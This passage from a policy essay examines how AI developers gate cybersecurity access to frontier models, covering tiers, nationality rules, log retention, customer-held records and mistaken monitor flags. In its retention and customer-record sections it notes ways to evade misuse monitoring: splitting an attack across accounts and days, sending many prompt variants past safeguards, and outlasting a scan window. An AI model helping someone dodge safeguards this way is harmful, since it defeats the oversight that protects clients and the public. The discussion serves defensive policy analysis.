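Anthropic's new tiers may have narrowed what a lone researcher can do. In a September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told an applicant that it would stop blocking "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" by default. Existing members keep their old access to older models, but Anthropic assigns them to one of the new tiers for newer models. A researcher who joined in September could therefore face tighter restrictions on a new model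 than on an old one. However, the old programme didn't include Mythos.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its guide why Red Team Access is only for organisations. The most likely reason is that the controls it requires depend on an employer who manages the devices, restricts the network and screens the staff. The researcher could try to get around this by forming a company. If the public catalogue credited the next flaw she found to the company, she would have one of the proofs that Anthropic accepts from established testing firms. Her existing credits wouldn't count, because they are in her own name. She would also have to attest that her company had run a background check on her.

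Without such credit or accreditation, the company would need to be at least a year old and have a second certified tester. None of this would make her more trustworthy than she was before registering the company.

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes how Claude blocked a researcher's work one morning and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon. This is only one case, though, and it happened under the earlier single-tier programme.

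### Rules about countries

Synack's country rule excludes researchers living in China, even those who have responsibly reported hundreds of flaws. Anthropic wrote in October that it considers an organisation's legal and regulatory environment, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them.

Diversion means the model or its output reaches someone the developer hasn't approved, perhaps because a user sells it or a thief steals an account. A researcher's past conduct is some evidence of whether she would sell it. Her record is little help in predicting whether she would hand it over if a government ordered her to (compelled access), because someone who always obeys the law may be the most likely to comply.

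The risk that a government will force a researcher to hand over her access is therefore a reasonable ground for refusing her, even if she has done nothing wrong. This risk justifies a rule about location better than one about nationality, since a government can more easily seize a laptop in its own country than in another. Moving abroad doesn't remove the risk entirely, because the government may still threaten her relatives.

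In June 2026, the US government briefly imposed a much broader nationality rule. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the rule effectively barred everyone but US nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that security experts urged the government to reverse it. The rule covered even British and Australian researchers, whom Synack accepts for US government work. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026).

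### Developers as gatekeepers

Whoever decides which security professionals get access also has power over their businesses. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI limit misuse while making money from their strongest models.

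The developers also compete with some of their applicants. OpenAI sells Codex Security and Anthropic sells Claude Security, both of which look for flaws in customers' code. There is no public evidence that either company has refused an applicant for being a rival. But neither publishes its refusals with reasons, so outsiders would have trouble telling if one had.

OpenAI has said that it wants to use "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. It thinks it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin says in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. At the time, Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to the organisations in Project Glasswing.

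OpenAI's process is only partly objective. It checks whether an applicant's passport is genuine, which is a question of fact, but it also weighs the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's published list of acceptable evidence is more objective, at least for Red Team Access, but the lone browser researcher loses out because the list is clear about what counts. Objective criteria prevent favouritism, but they can be poor measures of trustworthiness.

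*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that restricted access favours companies that can afford "high-tier compliance contracts", while the open-source projects they depend on have no such budgets. Independent maintainers are then left to deal with the flaws other people find with these tools. This criticism fits the upper tiers better than the lower ones. Maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and OpenAI says that buying a contract doesn't by itself guarantee access to its specialised models. But a volunteer project is unlikely to have the managed devices and certified testers that Red Team Access calls for.

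Outsiders who want to check the developers' claims are also excluded. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reported in June that independent researchers hadn't been able to verify Anthropic's claims about Mythos. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said it was hard to judge the model's significance without more hands-on testing. Government institutes have since tested several such models, but university researchers may ask different questions.

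Exclusion also affects security if honest researchers move to tools that nobody monitors. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told InternetUA that the restrictions push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) also reports that researchers are leaving American models for open ones. It is unclear how many have moved, and both reports came out before Anthropic introduced its new tiers.

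### Alternatives to refusal

Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days, which mainly helps those who sent the wrong document. While it reviews an application for a higher tier, it gives the applicant any lower tier they qualify for, so a testing firm waiting for Red Team Access can start checking reported flaws. This interim access doesn't help the lone browser researcher, because she already has the highest tier open to individuals.

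Supervised access would help her more. The developer, or a testing firm it trusts, could let her build and test exploits in a closed workspace like the one described earlier for open-source code. It could then pass her findings directly to the browser's maker. If she sold a flaw she remembered, the record would include her name.

This could also work as probation. If she reported 50 flaws over six months and could explain every request she made, the developer would have better evidence of her conduct than any certificate provides. A patient thief could pass the same test, though his reports would still have helped to fix 50 flaws. The developer should still refuse people it has specific reason to distrust, because someone could memorize a short exploit and use it outside the workspace.

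A workspace would help the researcher in China less. It would leave little on her laptop for the police to seize, but they could still order her to describe what she had found. Export rules might also forbid her to use the model remotely, whatever controls the operator added.

Somebody has to pay for the desktops and for people to review the work. If researchers pay, supervised access may exclude the same people as before. Researchers would also have to let the operator record how they find flaws, the skill they earn their living from.

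### What a thief would find in the record

In the hospital test, a complete record would include the hospital's name, its network layout, the flaw in its appliance, a working exploit and a detailed account of the tester's methods. It might also include patient records. Anyone who stole the record would get all this without passing any checks or using a model.

One developer's records could cover thousands of tests. By early June, Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and only 14% of them had fixes as of May 22, according to The Next Web. That left roughly 8,600 unfixed. An undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, InternetUA reports, so even a small part of such a record could be worth stealing.

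Some researchers avoid the problem by working locally. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, which buys exploits, told InternetUA that his colleagues mostly use the leading cloud models to work out how software functions. They find flaws and write exploits on the company's own systems to keep that work under its control. If other firms do the same, AI developers will have fewer records of the most sensitive work than of other work.

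Recording may also breach a tester's contract with the hospital if it forbids her to share the hospital's data with other companies, including an AI developer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that adding another "trusted data vendor" means businesses have to notify all their customers and update contracts. A testing firm should therefore settle with the client before the test whether this data may be shared, because it can't take back a prompt it has already sent.

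### Thirty days, two years or six

Developers keep prompts because some misuse is visible only across many requests. A tester could hide an attack by asking for one part of it on Monday and another on Thursday, using two accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes another example, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If the developer deleted each request immediately, it couldn't compare them.

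Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the company argues for keeping data for a meaningful period, but not for 30 days in particular. Keeping records longer would give investigators more evidence, but it would also expose more data if the records were stolen. Trenchant learned of the leak about 30 months after Williams started selling its exploits, so a record of his first sale kept for only 30 days would have been deleted long before then.

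By default, nobody at Anthropic can read these conversations. If software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic says they can't alter the log of their access. Such a log is a stronger safeguard than a promise of confidentiality because it leaves evidence if a reviewer opens a conversation without good reason, though someone still has to check the log.

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a flagged session past the 30-day limit, for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention. Software is more likely to flag a request for a working exploit than a question about passwords, so the most dangerous parts of the record may be kept the longest.

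An employer may be able to see much older material. Anthropic makes some activity available to organisations through its Compliance API, which can include transcripts of work in its coding tool, Claude Code. These transcripts are kept for six years unless the organisation chooses another period. A freelancer should ask both the testing firm and the developer how long they keep her work.

Anthropic promises not to train models on retained data without the customer's express permission. This protects a researcher's methods from one use she might object to. But the customer is usually the firm, which could give permission without asking her.

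### When the customer keeps the record

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced in September and is introducing in phases, would let eligible organisations hold the record themselves, though Anthropic's software would still scan it for signs of misuse. Customers could choose the storage, the encryption keys and the fully automated review separately. The table compares Anthropic's standard arrangement for Mythos-class models with one that uses all three options.

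| | Standard retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the record is | With Anthropic or a cloud provider | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who controls the encryption keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider, unless the customer adds its own | The customer |
| Who scans for misuse | Anthropic's software | Anthropic's software |
| Who investigates a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff |

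This would solve much of the confidentiality problem. A bank could keep the record on systems it already uses for sensitive data, and staff it has cleared to see that data would investigate any flags. Anthropic designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, including many large banks. Help Net Security notes that these were a self-selected group of large buyers, so their needs may differ from those of a small testing firm.

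The scheme is a weaker control when the customer misuses the model. Trenchant put Williams in charge of the inquiry into the leak he had caused. If a similar firm held its own record, an alert about someone in his position might go to that same person. In a two-person firm, people will often review alerts about their own activity.

Help Net Security also notes that the customer has to provide staff to review the alerts and that Anthropic doesn't disclose how far back the automatic scan looks. If it looks back 30 days, for example, someone could spread an attack over three months to make the pattern harder to detect.

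Developers could reduce these risks without reading every client's secrets. For Red Team Access, Anthropic could let a firm store the record but still require outside review of flags. Anthropic could also keep a fingerprint of each day's record, a short code that software calculates from the contents. If the firm later changed or deleted a line, the record would no longer match its fingerprint. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the exploit or the patient data, but it couldn't restore deleted lines either.

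Alternatively, the hospital could hold the record of its own test. It already knows most of the secrets the record contains and has good reason to look into suspicious requests. But it may not have anyone who can interpret those requests, and the researcher may not want a client to have a complete account of her methods.

### Contesting a mistaken flag

Even an accurate monitor will mostly flag honest people if misuse is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme has 5,000 users, of whom 20 misuse it. Each month the monitor flags 90% of the misusers and 2% of everyone else:

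misusers flagged = 20 × 0.90 = 18

honest users flagged = 4,980 × 0.02 ≈ 100

About 85% of the flagged users are honest. If the developer automatically closed every flagged account, it would cut off more than five honest users for each misuser.

A researcher who thinks the software has made a mistake can complain through a fairly basic process. Before the October relaunch, Anthropic told users to check that they were in the right account and that the work was allowed, then submit a report or appeal form. It doesn't mention the form in its current guide. In June OpenAI asked users to contact support with the exact error message, the model, the time and a "brief redacted description of the task". Neither company promised a deadline or an explanation in these instructions.

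The redacted description is sensible because the researcher may not be allowed to name the client or describe the flaw, but it may leave out the facts that would clear her. If the developer already had a reference for her test and its approved targets, a reviewer could confirm with the testing firm that the hospital had agreed to the test, and she wouldn't have to disclose anything more.

If the monitoring software flags a researcher, the developer could move her to a lower tier during the review instead of closing her account, unless there are signs of an attack in progress. The developer should also tell her about the flag. If the review clears her, the developer should delete the flagged session on the normal schedule, because otherwise a mistake by the software could keep her client's secrets on file for two years.
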